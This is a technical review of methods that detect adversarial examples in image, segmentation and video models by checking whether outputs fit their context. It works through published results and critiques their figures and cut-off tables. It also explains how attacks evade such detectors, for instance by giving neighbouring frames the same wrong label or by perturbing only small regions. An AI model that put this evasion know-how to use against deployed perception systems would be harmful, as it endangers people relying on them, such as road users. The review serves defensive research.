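# Detecting adversarial examples by checking whether an input fits its context

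## Adversarial examples, and context as a way to detect them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a well-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti. An image model then read it as a "Speed Limit 45" sign in every lab photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. A driver would be unlikely to make that mistake, because the sign is still red and octagonal and because its surroundings suggest a stop sign. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Connecting the Dots* that stop signs tend to come with stop lines, pedestrian crossings and street nameplates. A speed limit sign seldom has a pedestrian crossing beside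 it, so if the model reports one next to a crossing, the report is suspect regardless of how the sign itself looks.

Several defences automate this reasoning. They use context, meaning information outside the item being judged that bears on what the item can be, such as nearby pixels, earlier and later video frames, other objects in the scene, or how an object moves. These defences leave the model unchanged and add a separate check that flags an input when the model's output does not fit the context. A flag does not recover the right answer, but it lets the system respond cautiously. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base.

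### Perturbations, patches and what the attacker knows

The perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the input. Researchers usually limit its size, since otherwise the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, the attacker starts from an input *x* that the model classifies correctly and looks for an *x′* within a distance ε of *x* that the model classifies differently. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class, such as the speed limit sign, and untargeted if it accepts any wrong class.

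One common measure of distance, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel in the image by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) attacked models that take both images and text, and found that those whose image-reading component had not been trained to resist attacks were severely vulnerable at this limit.

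An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern, often printed or projected, that covers only part of the scene but can change the pixels there by any amount. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a physical patch of 160 pixels changed a model's top answer from "bicycle" (confidence 0.95) to "motorbike" (0.36), and a digital patch of 60 pixels changed it from "boat" (0.91) to "cat" (0.92). The second change should be easier to detect from context, because a cat is unusual where a harbour scene would lead one to expect a boat, while a motorbike fits in nearly every street where a bicycle does.

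The attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as the amount of change allowed. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters, or its parameters but not the training data. NIST's white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Many papers use "white-box" more narrowly. For example, in their main tests Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model but no knowledge that a defence existed.

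A detection rate measured against an attacker who does not know about the detector is best read as an upper bound. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods, and that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each. It also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

### The models under attack

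An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, and a video classifier assigns one to a clip. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel (as road, car or pedestrian, for example), so an attack can change the labels across an entire street scene. Audio can be attacked too. NIST describes an attack on speech recognition in which a recording very close to the original is transcribed as whatever text the attacker chose.

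An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names the class of each. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a fast detector at the time, does this. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains any object and the probability of each class. It then multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold.

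Li and colleagues sort attacks on object detectors by their goal. A miscategorisation attack changes the class of an object. A hiding attack removes an object from the output, for instance by lowering the detector's confidence in it below the threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object where there is only background. Hiding attacks are difficult for a context check because they leave no suspicious object to examine, so the check has to detect that an expected object is missing.

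*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the original stop-sign stickers did not fool these models. Within a year, Eykholt and colleagues had adapted their method to allow for changes in the sign's size and position. Outdoors, YOLO v2 then missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames when a printed poster covered it, and in 63.5% when it carried stickers.

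Object detectors already use context to some extent, because they learn from photographs in which objects appear in their usual surroundings. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) exploited this by computing perturbations over backgrounds where the object plausibly appears, so that their attacks would work in real streets. *ContextShift* (2026) treats the same dependence as a weakness, since a background can predict an object in the training data without having anything to do with what the object is. A model's own use of context probably gives little protection, because an attacker who optimises against the model also optimises against its use of context. With a separate context check, the attacker would at least have to defeat both the model and the check.

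### How a check works

Nearly every check compares the model's output with an expectation that comes from the context, computes a score for how far they disagree, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The defender can set the threshold using only clean data, which avoids tuning the check to known attacks. Xu and colleagues, for instance, chose the value that no more than 5% of their legitimate images exceeded.

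*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a recent example for driving scenes. An object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately, process the same image. The check counts how many objects the two models agree on, which requires a measure of whether two boxes are in the same place.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two areas divided by their combined area. Take two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted 5 pixels to the side of the other. They share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is one third. Chen and colleagues suggest 50% as the threshold for a match, and they require the same class label as well, so these two boxes would not count. (In segmentation the usual figure is the mean IoU, or mIoU, which averages the overlap across classes.)

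Suppose the object detector detects 12 objects, the segmentation model detects 8, and 7 of them match. The matched share is 7/12 for the detector and 7/8 for the segmentation model. Chen and colleagues combine the two shares with a harmonic mean, which gives an agreement of 0.7, or a disagreement of 0.3. Suppose this image is one of four clean images, with disagreement scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four attacked images score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the check flags images that score above 0.5, it wrongly flags one clean image, a false positive rate of 25%, and catches three attacked images, a recall of 75%. A threshold of 0.35 would catch all four attacked images at the same false positive rate, and a threshold of 0.65 would flag no clean images and still catch three attacked ones.

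The ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The eight images make sixteen such pairs, and the attacked image scores higher in fifteen of them, which gives 0.94. Although this is a good score, the check raised a false alarm on a quarter of the clean images at two of the three thresholds above. Anyone using a check needs to know its false positive rate at a particular threshold, especially because real attacks are rare.

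Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images and copies perturbed within an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Every pair reached a ROC-AUC above 0.85, most exceeded 0.95, and the headline figure is 0.999. The check often worked even when the attack damaged both models. In one case, a perturbation computed against an object detector also cut the segmentation model's accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models made different mistakes and so still disagreed. The weak point is that Chen and colleagues computed each perturbation against one model at a time. A perturbation optimised to make both models make the *same* mistake would be a much harder test.

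### Where the context comes from

Some checks need only the input itself. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) cut overlapping patches out of an image, segment each patch separately and compare the labels in the overlap. The pixels there are identical in both patches, and only their surroundings differ. The labels mostly agree on a clean image. They tend to agree less on an adversarial one, because a perturbation computed for the whole image tends to lose its effect when the image is cut into patches. The two-model check of Chen and colleagues is similar, since it also takes its second prediction from the same image.

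Other checks rely on learned regularities of the world, such as which objects usually appear near stop signs. Li and colleagues trained one such system, SCEME, on ordinary photographs. *ContextShift* measures how well an object fits a background using normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. A check of this sort can catch a wrong answer even when the model assigns it full confidence. However, the wrong answer has to be unlikely in its context, so the check would probably miss the motorbike in place of the bicycle. It may also flag a real object in an odd place.

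Context can also come from measurements taken at other moments or by other sensors. An object that was a car in the last frame should still be a car in this one, and something the model labels a pedestrian should not move at motorway speed. NIST distinguishes sparse attacks on video, which perturb a few frames, from dense attacks, which perturb all of them. Neighbouring frames are more useful against sparse attacks, which leave most of them clean.

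Some cars on sale already make crude use of information from earlier moments. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Only two of 30 combinations of sign, attack, car and the stand-in model used to compute the attack had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. They found that this was partly because the car keeps a recognised sign in memory until it has driven past. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. The same memory helps an appearing attack, which needs to succeed only once. Information from other moments helps the car only if it is compared with the present, and this design stores the information without making that comparison.

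### Checks that only transform the input

Feature squeezing, a similar-looking method by Xu and colleagues, uses no context in this sense. It simplifies the image, either by reducing the number of possible colours or by smoothing each pixel towards its neighbours, and runs the model again. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are unchanged, to 2, when the model switches from certainty in one class to certainty in another. If the image is squeezed in several ways, the method uses the largest score.

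The method detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on a set of handwritten digits and 85% on two sets of colour photographs when attackers were unaware of it, with false positive rates around 5%. These averages include some poor results, such as a detection rate of only 21% on one of the photograph sets for the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) soon reported that stronger settings of existing attacks evaded it with little visible distortion.

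Feature squeezing tests whether the model's answer stays the same after a small change to the image. It doesn't represent streets or crossings, so it can't detect a wrong answer that stays the same. The stop-sign stickers fooled the model across many distances and angles, which is some reason to doubt that a slight blur would stop them from working. Cutting an image into overlapping patches also transforms it, but this tests context because the pixels in the overlap stay the same while their surroundings change.

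### Who controls the context

These checks assume that the attacker has not altered the context. That is plausible for a sticker on a road sign. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stop-sign attack on the premise that the attacker cannot manipulate the background, which also changes as the car approaches. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only one object or region. Under these assumptions, the attacker cannot alter the pedestrian crossing.

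An attacker with digital access to the image can also change the context, because an L-infinity limit allows changes to every pixel, including those that show the crossing. Even without digital access, an attacker can sometimes affect the whole image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera lens instead of the object, so it lies in front of the whole scene. The evidence for any of these defences therefore depends on whether the attacker can alter the context along with the target so that the two still agree.

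## Segmentation: comparing overlapping parts of one image

A semantic segmentation model labels each pixel based partly on its surroundings. A grey area could be road, wall or overcast sky, and the rest of the image shows which it is. The check by Xiao and colleagues relies on this dependence when it compares overlapping crops of one image.

### How the check works

They began by measuring how far the label of a single pixel depends on its surroundings. Take a pixel *m* and cut *K* random square crops from the image, all of them containing *m*. The model segments each crop as if it were a complete image, so it labels *m* a total of *K* times. Let Vₘ[j] be the share of these labels that name class *j*. The entropy of the pixel is then

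H(m) = −Σⱼ Vₘ[j] log Vₘ[j]

If ten crops all give "road", the entropy is 0. If nine give "road" and one gives "pavement", it is 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and an even split gives 0.69. On clean images, the high values lie along the outlines of objects, where pixels are hard to label even without an attack. Attacked images have clearly higher entropy.

The check takes two crops of the image. The first is a 512-by-512-pixel square at a random position, and the second is the same size but shifted right and down by 32 to 64 pixels, also at random. The model segments each crop separately, and the check measures how well the labels agree where the crops overlap. It repeats this for *K* pairs and flags the image if the average agreement falls below a threshold.

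When two crops of 512 by 512 pixels are shifted by 48 pixels in each direction, they share an area of 464 by 464 pixels, or 82% of each crop. Across the permitted shifts, the share ranges from about 77% to 88%. The two crops therefore show nearly the same content, and each has only an L-shaped border that the other lacks. Both differ much more from the whole image. In Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs, images measure 2048 by 1024 pixels, so a crop covers one eighth of the image.

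The measure of agreement is the mean IoU. Write nᵢⱼ for the number of shared pixels that the first crop labels as class *i* and the second as class *j*, and N for the number of classes. Then

mIoU = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ)

The fraction is the IoU of one class, and the score is its average over the classes. Xiao and colleagues set the threshold from clean images only. On Cityscapes they used the lowest score in a set of clean images. On BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, they chose a value that lets through more than 95% of clean images. (Their appendix puts the false positive rate there at 95%, presumably a slip for 5%.)

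### Why a perturbation may fail on a crop

An attacker computes the perturbation for the whole image. The optimisation can change any pixel that influences a label, including pixels far from the one being relabelled, and it doesn't favour perturbations that still work when part of the image is missing. Cropping removes seven eighths of a Cityscapes image, and with it much of what may have supported the false label. The label of a real car is more robust because the wheels, windows and outline are all evidence of a car, and most of them remain in the crop.

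This explanation is plausible, but Xiao and colleagues gave stronger evidence for the effect than for its cause. The explanation is also incomplete, because the check compares the crops only with each other, not with the labels for the whole image. The crops agree on the correct street if the perturbation stops working in both, and on the wrong street if it works fully in both. The score falls only when the perturbation fails unevenly, leaving false labels in one crop that are absent from the same area of the other.

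### The original results

Xiao and colleagues tested two segmentation models, DRN (dilated residual networks) and DLA (deep layer aggregation), on both datasets. They attacked the models with two methods, DAG (dense adversary generation) and Houdini. DAG changes the image step by step and keeps working on the pixels that do not yet have the attacker's label. Houdini optimises a substitute objective that combines the model's confidence with the task's error measure.

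Both methods need a target, which is the set of labels the attacker wants the model to produce. One target was a picture of Hello Kitty drawn in class labels, and another, called "pure", gave every pixel the same class. The BDD100K targets also included a real street scene without cars, which is closer to what a malicious attacker might want. The appendix adds the text "ECCV 2018", a pattern of 19 stripes, and a target that replaces each class with another by shifting the class numbers.

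Against attackers who did not know about the check, comparing a single pair of crops gave a ROC-AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on Cityscapes. Five pairs raised it to 1.00 for every model, attack and main target. On BDD100K, five pairs gave at least 0.98. Using ten or fifty pairs changed the results little. Using fewer pairs saves computation, because five pairs contain as many pixels as 1.25 full Cityscapes images, while fifty contain as many as 12.5.

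Crops of random size, between 384 and 512 pixels, worked about as well. In the appendix, the DRN figures for this experiment are identical on the two datasets, including the margins of error, which suggests that someone copied numbers into the wrong table. The duplication does not affect the main results.

### Blurring, and an attacker who knows the check

As a baseline, Xiao and colleagues blurred the image and compared its labels before and after. At first this detected attacks almost as well as comparing overlapping parts, with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 or higher on Cityscapes. They then tested it against an attacker who knew about the blur. A blur is a fixed calculation, so the attacker can add it to the front of the model as an extra layer and optimise through it.

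The blur check failed for the Hello Kitty target. At the strongest blur, its ROC-AUC was 0 for both models and both attacks, meaning that every attacked image kept its labels under blurring better than every clean image did. A defender could respond by flagging unusually stable images, but an attacker who knew this could presumably aim for ordinary stability. Surprisingly, the "pure" target remained fairly easy to detect, with values between 0.71 and 1.00.

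The adaptive attack on the crop check is harder to construct because the attacker cannot know which crops the defender will draw. At full Cityscapes resolution there are more than 600 million possible pairs of crops. Xiao and colleagues let the attacker draw *K* random crops at every step and push both the whole image and those crops towards the target. The check still scored 1.00 on Cityscapes with five or more pairs. On BDD100K with fifty pairs, its lowest score was 0.93, for the Houdini attack with the Hello Kitty target on the DLA model.

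They attribute this to the size of the search space. That argument is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, since crops a few pixels apart are almost the same image, and a perturbation that works on a large sample of crops might well work on the rest. Also, with a single pair of crops on Cityscapes, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one in seven of eight settings. An attacker who knows about the check can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack should never do worse. The adaptive attack was probably poorly optimised, and a better one probably exists.

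Two of the test's restrictions may have contributed. The attack stopped after about 300 steps, roughly three times as many as the ordinary attack needed. Xiao and colleagues also capped the perturbation at 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, measured as the root mean square over the image, because anything larger was already very visible. This is about 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is generous for an attack meant to go unnoticed. But the test doesn't cover printed posters or stickers, where the attacker accepts a visible change in a small area.

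### A small change to the labels

Nearly all of these targets change labels across the whole image, so the predicted labels for two overlapping crops can differ in many places. Even the target showing a street without cars replaces one scene with another. But an attacker who wants a vehicle to miss one pedestrian needs to change only a small fraction of the labels.

Suppose two crops share an area of 100 pixels. In the first crop the model labels 90 of these pixels as road and 10 as pedestrian, and in the second it labels all 100 as road. The IoU for road is 90/100, or 0.9. The IoU for pedestrian is 0, because no pixel has that label in both crops. If the average includes only classes that occur in both crops, the mIoU is 0.9 and the missing pedestrian has hardly any effect. If it includes every class that occurs in either crop, the mIoU is 0.45.

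Xiao and colleagues define N as the number of unique classes "appearing in both" parts, which could mean classes found in each part or classes found in at least one. They refer readers to the supplementary material for the routine that computes the score, but the appendix gives only the routine that selects the crops. The results for the "pure" target, where one class covers everything, hint that a class found in only one part does count. A few stray pixels of a second class would then roughly halve the score. That might be why this target stayed detectable even after the attacker had adapted to the blur, but this is a guess.

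Counting such classes would not solve the problem in a real street, because averaging over classes and pairs weakens the signal. If the shared area contains eight classes and the pedestrian disappears from one crop, the score for that pair falls by at most one eighth. If a quarter of all pairs include the pedestrian, and the two crops disagree about it every time, the average over all pairs falls by about 0.03. Counting these classes would also lower the scores of clean images, since a distant pole that the model recognises in only one crop reduces the score as much as a missing pedestrian.

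### Tests by other researchers

Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann, of the Swiss university EPFL, took part in two tests of the crop check. In the first, published with two colleagues in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), they used the DAG and Houdini attacks on two other segmentation models, again with targets that covered the whole image. The check scored between 0.90 and 1.00, which confirms the original result for attackers who do not know about it.

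The same work also proposes an alternative to comparing crops. A generative model produces a street image from the predicted labels, and the check compares the edge directions in that image with those in the photograph. If an attack has made the labels describe a different scene, the generated image looks nothing like the photograph. This method also scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and it needs only one pass through each model instead of fifty pairs of crops.

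The second test is more informative. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, also attacked small parts of the scene. Some of their attacks perturb static things, such as road and buildings, to make the model relabel cars and pedestrians as background. They ran the crop check with fifty pairs on images at half the original resolution, so each crop of 256 by 256 pixels covered an eighth of the image, as in the original setup. The ranges below are for four segmentation models.

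| What the attacker perturbs | What the attacker wants to relabel | Share of pixels mislabelled | ROC-AUC, crop check | ROC-AUC, redrawing check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | Whole image | 82–92% | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fixed patch | Whole image | 4–60% | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–1.00 |
| All static areas | Moving objects | 12–14% | 0.57–0.61 | 0.69–0.76 |
| A few patches in static areas | Moving objects | 1.7–43% | 0.50–0.59 | 0.65–0.82 |

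When the attack relabelled only moving objects, the crop check performed close to chance. The attacks were not designed to evade the check, so it can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it.

Nakka and Salzmann explain that local attacks leave the agreement between crops close to its level on a clean image. The number of wrong labels cannot fully explain this, because on one model, PSANet, the fixed patch mislabelled 60% of the image and the crop check still reached only 0.65. A likely cause is that the check compares crops only with each other. Two crops may agree because both miss the patch and are labelled correctly, or because both contain all of it and get the same wrong labels. Comparing each crop with the labels for the whole image might catch more of these cases, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, because a crop of a clean image lacks context that the model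 normally uses.

Nakka and Salzmann's own check measures how far the segmentation model's internal features at each pixel lie from the features typical of each class. It scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the three kinds of local attack. However, it had an advantage over the crop check because they trained it on 80% of their data and tested it on the rest, so its training data probably included attacks of the same kind. They did not report an attack designed to evade it.

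### Transfer between models, and stronger attacks

The sensitivity to cropping resembles another finding from 2018. Xiao and colleagues trained three DRN models that differed only in their random starting values, and computed attacks on one of them that made it give at least 96% of the pixels the attacker's label. The attacked images had little effect on the other two models. With image classifiers built from the same networks, attacks on one often fooled another. Xiao and colleagues suggested that each segmentation model captures spatial context in its own way. If so, a segmentation model would be harder to attack without access to it, because attackers without access usually compute the perturbation on a substitute model.

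Later work weakened this conclusion. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) attributed low transfer to the way segmentation models recognise objects at several scales, and reported high transfer with a new attack. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still describes existing attacks as often transferring poorly, and reports an average gain of 8.55% in success rate over the best earlier methods. The low transfer that Xiao and colleagues found in 2018 was therefore at least partly due to the attacks they used, and the same could be true of the sensitivity to cropping. A perturbation that works on several models depends less on the details of one calculation, so it may also survive a change of crop.

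Attacks on segmentation have become stronger in other ways. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with the pixels where the model is least confident and spreads the perturbation to those where it is more confident. *TsallisPGD* (2026) adapts the weight given to each part of the gradient. Such attacks may not be harder for the crop check to detect, because more damage across the image leaves more places where the crops' segmentations can differ. A small change that stays the same in every crop would be harder to detect.

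### Later checks for segmentation

Since 2018, most researchers have compared something other than overlapping crops. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner et al., 2022) uses a model that estimates depth as well as class labels. The edge of a car should appear at the same place in the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation, so the check extracts the edges from all three and compares them in pairs. The paper also trains the model to keep these edges aligned on clean images. To evade the check, an attacker must make the false labels and a false depth map match each other and the edges in the photograph.

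Maag and colleagues use a simpler method in *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023). They compute the entropy of the model's class probabilities, which shows how unsure the model is about each pixel, and combine such values into features of the whole image. Xiao and colleagues' entropy instead measures how often the label changes from crop to crop. Maag and colleagues' method needs only one pass through the model, but it depends on attacks making the model more or less certain than it is on clean images. *EGRNet* (2026) examines a network's internal signals, while *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) takes features from separate, already trained image models.

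The dependence on certainty is a weakness. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, compared several checks on Cityscapes at five perturbation strengths. Plain entropy reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96 against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Against a 60-step attack by Metzen and colleagues, it reached 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The check by Maag and colleagues did best on the one-step attack, which they had trained it on, and generalised poorly to the others.

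Görnhardt and colleagues' own method looks for contradictions within the label of a single pixel. For each pixel, their model outputs a string of bits instead of a class. Each class has a codeword, and any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits. The shortest such code for the 19 classes of Cityscapes has 32 bits. The model predicts each bit separately, so the bits can contradict one another, and the method measures how far they are from any valid mixture of classes. The best version scored 0.76 against the Metzen attack and 0.80 overall. Feature squeezing scored 0.78 and 0.81, but needed three passes through the model instead of one. The overall figures include random noise as well as attacks, and noise was much harder to detect than most attacks with both methods.

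The overlapping-crop check compares only the predicted labels, not the model's confidence, so it might do better than entropy when the model is confidently wrong. But Görnhardt and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. No outside team seems to have published an adaptive attack on it, and nobody appears to have retested it in 2025 or 2026.

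## Video: comparing a frame with its neighbours

At 30 frames per second, a scene looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so a neighbouring frame can provide the second view of each pixel that the overlapping-crop check gets by cutting up an image. If a model labels one frame of a clip "playing the cello" and the next "hammering", at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

Two checks use this regularity. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) compares the labels of neighbouring frames directly. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), by the researchers who wrote the crop check, predicts the current frame from earlier ones before making a comparison. How much either check can detect depends partly on how many frames the attacker has altered.

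### Sparse and dense attacks

Sparse attacks, which leave most frames clean, suit video classifiers that read frames one at a time and carry information forward, because an error in one frame can spread to later ones. Jia and colleagues used a sparse attack that Wei, Zhu and Su had developed for such models. Thakur and Li (2021) report in *PAT* that this attack succeeds 60% of the time even when it perturbs a single frame.

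Other attacks perturb fewer frames, or only frames added to the video. Hwang (2021), in *Just One Moment*, perturbs exactly one frame, and a version of the attack works on clips that the attacker has not seen. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, append a few dummy frames, for instance with the text "thanks for watching", and perturb only those.

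*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes a dense attack, which perturbs every frame of a live video that the attacker cannot see in advance. A generative model produces a short clip of perturbations beforehand, and the attacker adds it to whatever the camera records. The perturbations also have to work wherever the classifier cuts the stream into clips, because the attacker doesn't know where the cuts will be. Comparing neighbouring frames helps against this attack only if the perturbation affects them differently.

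### Counting frames that differ from both neighbours

Jia and colleagues start from an ordinary video classifier, in which an image network reads each frame and a recurrent network (an LSTM) links the frames together. They remove the links, so that the model labels every frame separately. A frame is an exception if its label differs from the labels of both neighbours. The exception index is the share of exceptions in the clip:

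α = (1/T) Σₙ [f(n−1) ≠ f(n) and f(n+1) ≠ f(n)]

Here f(n) is the label of frame *n*, T is the number of frames, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The first and last frames have only one neighbour, so they never count. The check treats the clip as clean if α is below 0.175, reports a sparse attack if α is at least 0.175 but below 0.3, and reports a dense attack if α is 0.3 or higher.

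A 16-frame clip reaches the first threshold at three exceptions and the second at five. The table shows the formula's results for several patterns of wrong labels, assuming that the correct label is the same throughout and that isolated errors do not fall on the first or last frame.

| Wrong frames in a 16-frame clip | α | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1/16 = 0.0625 | clean |
| Two, with two correct frames between them | 2/16 = 0.125 | clean |
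| Two, with one correct frame between them | 3/16 = 0.1875 | sparse attack |
| Two adjacent frames, same wrong label | 0 | clean |
| Every second frame, same wrong label | 14/16 = 0.875 | dense attack |
| All frames, same wrong label | 0 | clean |

In the third row, the correct frame in the middle also counts as an exception, which pushes the clip over the threshold. The fourth and last rows show a blind spot in the formula. A label that lasts at least two frames never produces an exception, so half of a clip can be wrong with α still at 0 if the wrong frames come in pairs.

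An attacker who knows how the check works can therefore evade it easily by pushing neighbouring frames towards the same wrong label. A targeted dense attack may do this even if the attacker doesn't know about the check. The check also misses a single perturbed frame if it changes only its own label, which limits the check's use against attacks like Hwang's.

### How well the exception index worked

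To choose the thresholds, Jia and colleagues took 500 clean videos from UCF101, a standard collection of clips showing 101 human actions, and made a sparse and a dense adversarial copy of each. With a threshold of 0.175, they report that the method flagged 88% of the adversarial videos (recall) and that 68% of the videos it flagged were adversarial (precision).

These figures are inconsistent with the reported test set. At the lowest threshold listed, 0.075, recall is 95% and precision is 58%. With 1,000 attacked videos, the check would have caught 950. For those to be 58% of all flagged videos, it would have had to flag about 1,638, but the whole set contains only 1,500. If the set had equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, the figures for the chosen threshold would imply a false positive rate of about 41%.

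The second threshold separates dense from sparse attacks poorly. It correctly labels 75% of the dense attacks, with a precision of 58%. Since the test used 500 videos of each kind, the check must have labelled about 54% of the sparse attacks as dense. Jia and colleagues used the F1 score to choose this threshold, which scored 65%. Labelling every attack as dense would have scored 67%.

They needed this distinction because they wanted to repair attacked videos as well as flag them. For sparse attacks, they rebuilt the altered frames from matching patches of clean neighbours. This raised the classifier's accuracy on sparse attacks from 31% to 64% and lowered its accuracy on clean videos by only two percentage points. It did nothing against dense attacks, where the neighbours are perturbed too. For those, they compressed and reconstructed each frame separately, which raised accuracy from 59%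 to 73%.

On an equal mix of clean, sparse and dense videos, the full system classified 48% correctly, compared with 26% without any defence. Compressing every video without checking it first gave 44%, so the check and the choice of repair added only four points.

None of these tests involved an attacker trying to evade the check. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that Jia and colleagues considered only black-box attacks. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) notes the lack of an adaptive test.

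### AdvIT: predicting the current frame

Comparing labels frame by frame only makes sense if the correct answer stays the same. In segmentation or object detection it changes constantly, because objects move across the picture. AdvIT handles this with optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. If a car has moved 4 pixels to the right, the flow for its pixels is (4, 0).

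The check first estimates the flow from an earlier frame to the current one. It then adds random noise to the flow, which makes the result harder for an attacker to anticipate, and moves the earlier frame's pixels along the noisy flow. This step, called warping, predicts the current frame using only pixels from the earlier one. The model under attack then processes both the predicted and the actual frame, and the check measures how much the two outputs differ. It can repeat this with several earlier frames and combine the results.

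Comparing the frames' pixels instead of the model's outputs would work badly. Xiao and colleagues report that predicted and actual frames differ by 0.045 to 0.130 on average (root mean square), depending on the task and the number of earlier frames. These values suggest a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If so, even the smallest error is larger than the perturbation, which they limited to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.03. A pixel comparison would not separate the perturbation from ordinary prediction errors, but the model's output can still reveal it.

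The measure of disagreement depends on the task. For action recognition, where a model names what is happening in a clip, Xiao and colleagues replace all the frames with predicted ones. They collect the model's scores for every class in every frame and turn them into one probability distribution. A clip of 16 frames with 101 possible classes gives 1,616 probabilities. They do the same for the original clip and compare the two distributions P and Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

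KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Swapping P and Q changes the value, so the check averages the values from both orders.

For object detection, the check pairs each box detected in the predicted frame with the box in the actual frame that overlaps it most. The score is the average IoU of these pairs, regardless of class. If the detector finds four boxes in the predicted frame and each has a counterpart in the actual frame with an IoU of 0.95, the score is 0.95. If an attack hides one of the four objects in the actual frame, the score falls to 0.71.

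If the attack adds a fifth object instead, the score stays at 0.95, because the calculation starts from the boxes in the predicted frame and skips the new one. It also stays at 0.95 if a stop sign is misclassified as a speed limit sign and its box doesn't move. This measure can therefore miss appearing and miscategorisation attacks, although many attacks probably disturb the other boxes too. Tracking each object and its class over time would catch some of the attacks it misses.

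### Results for AdvIT

Xiao and colleagues tested segmentation with the same attacks and much the same targets as in their work on crops, and the ROC-AUC was 1.00 in every case. It was at least 0.97 for object detection and 0.98 for human pose estimation, which locates a person's joints. They attacked each frame independently in these tests, but the results hardly changed when they attacked the earlier frames too.

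AdvIT's high scores when the earlier frames are adversarial too imply that the perturbation usually does not survive warping. If it did, an attack that targets the same false labels in every frame, such as the 19 stripes, would make the predicted frame show stripes like the actual one, and the two would agree. In this case the check relies on the perturbation being fragile, much as feature squeezing does. When the earlier frames are clean, AdvIT compares the current frame with reliable information from another moment.

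Stronger perturbations were harder to detect, at least for object detection. The table gives the ROC-AUC by perturbation size (on the 0 to 255 scale) and number of earlier frames.

| Perturbation size | One earlier frame | Three earlier frames | Five earlier frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
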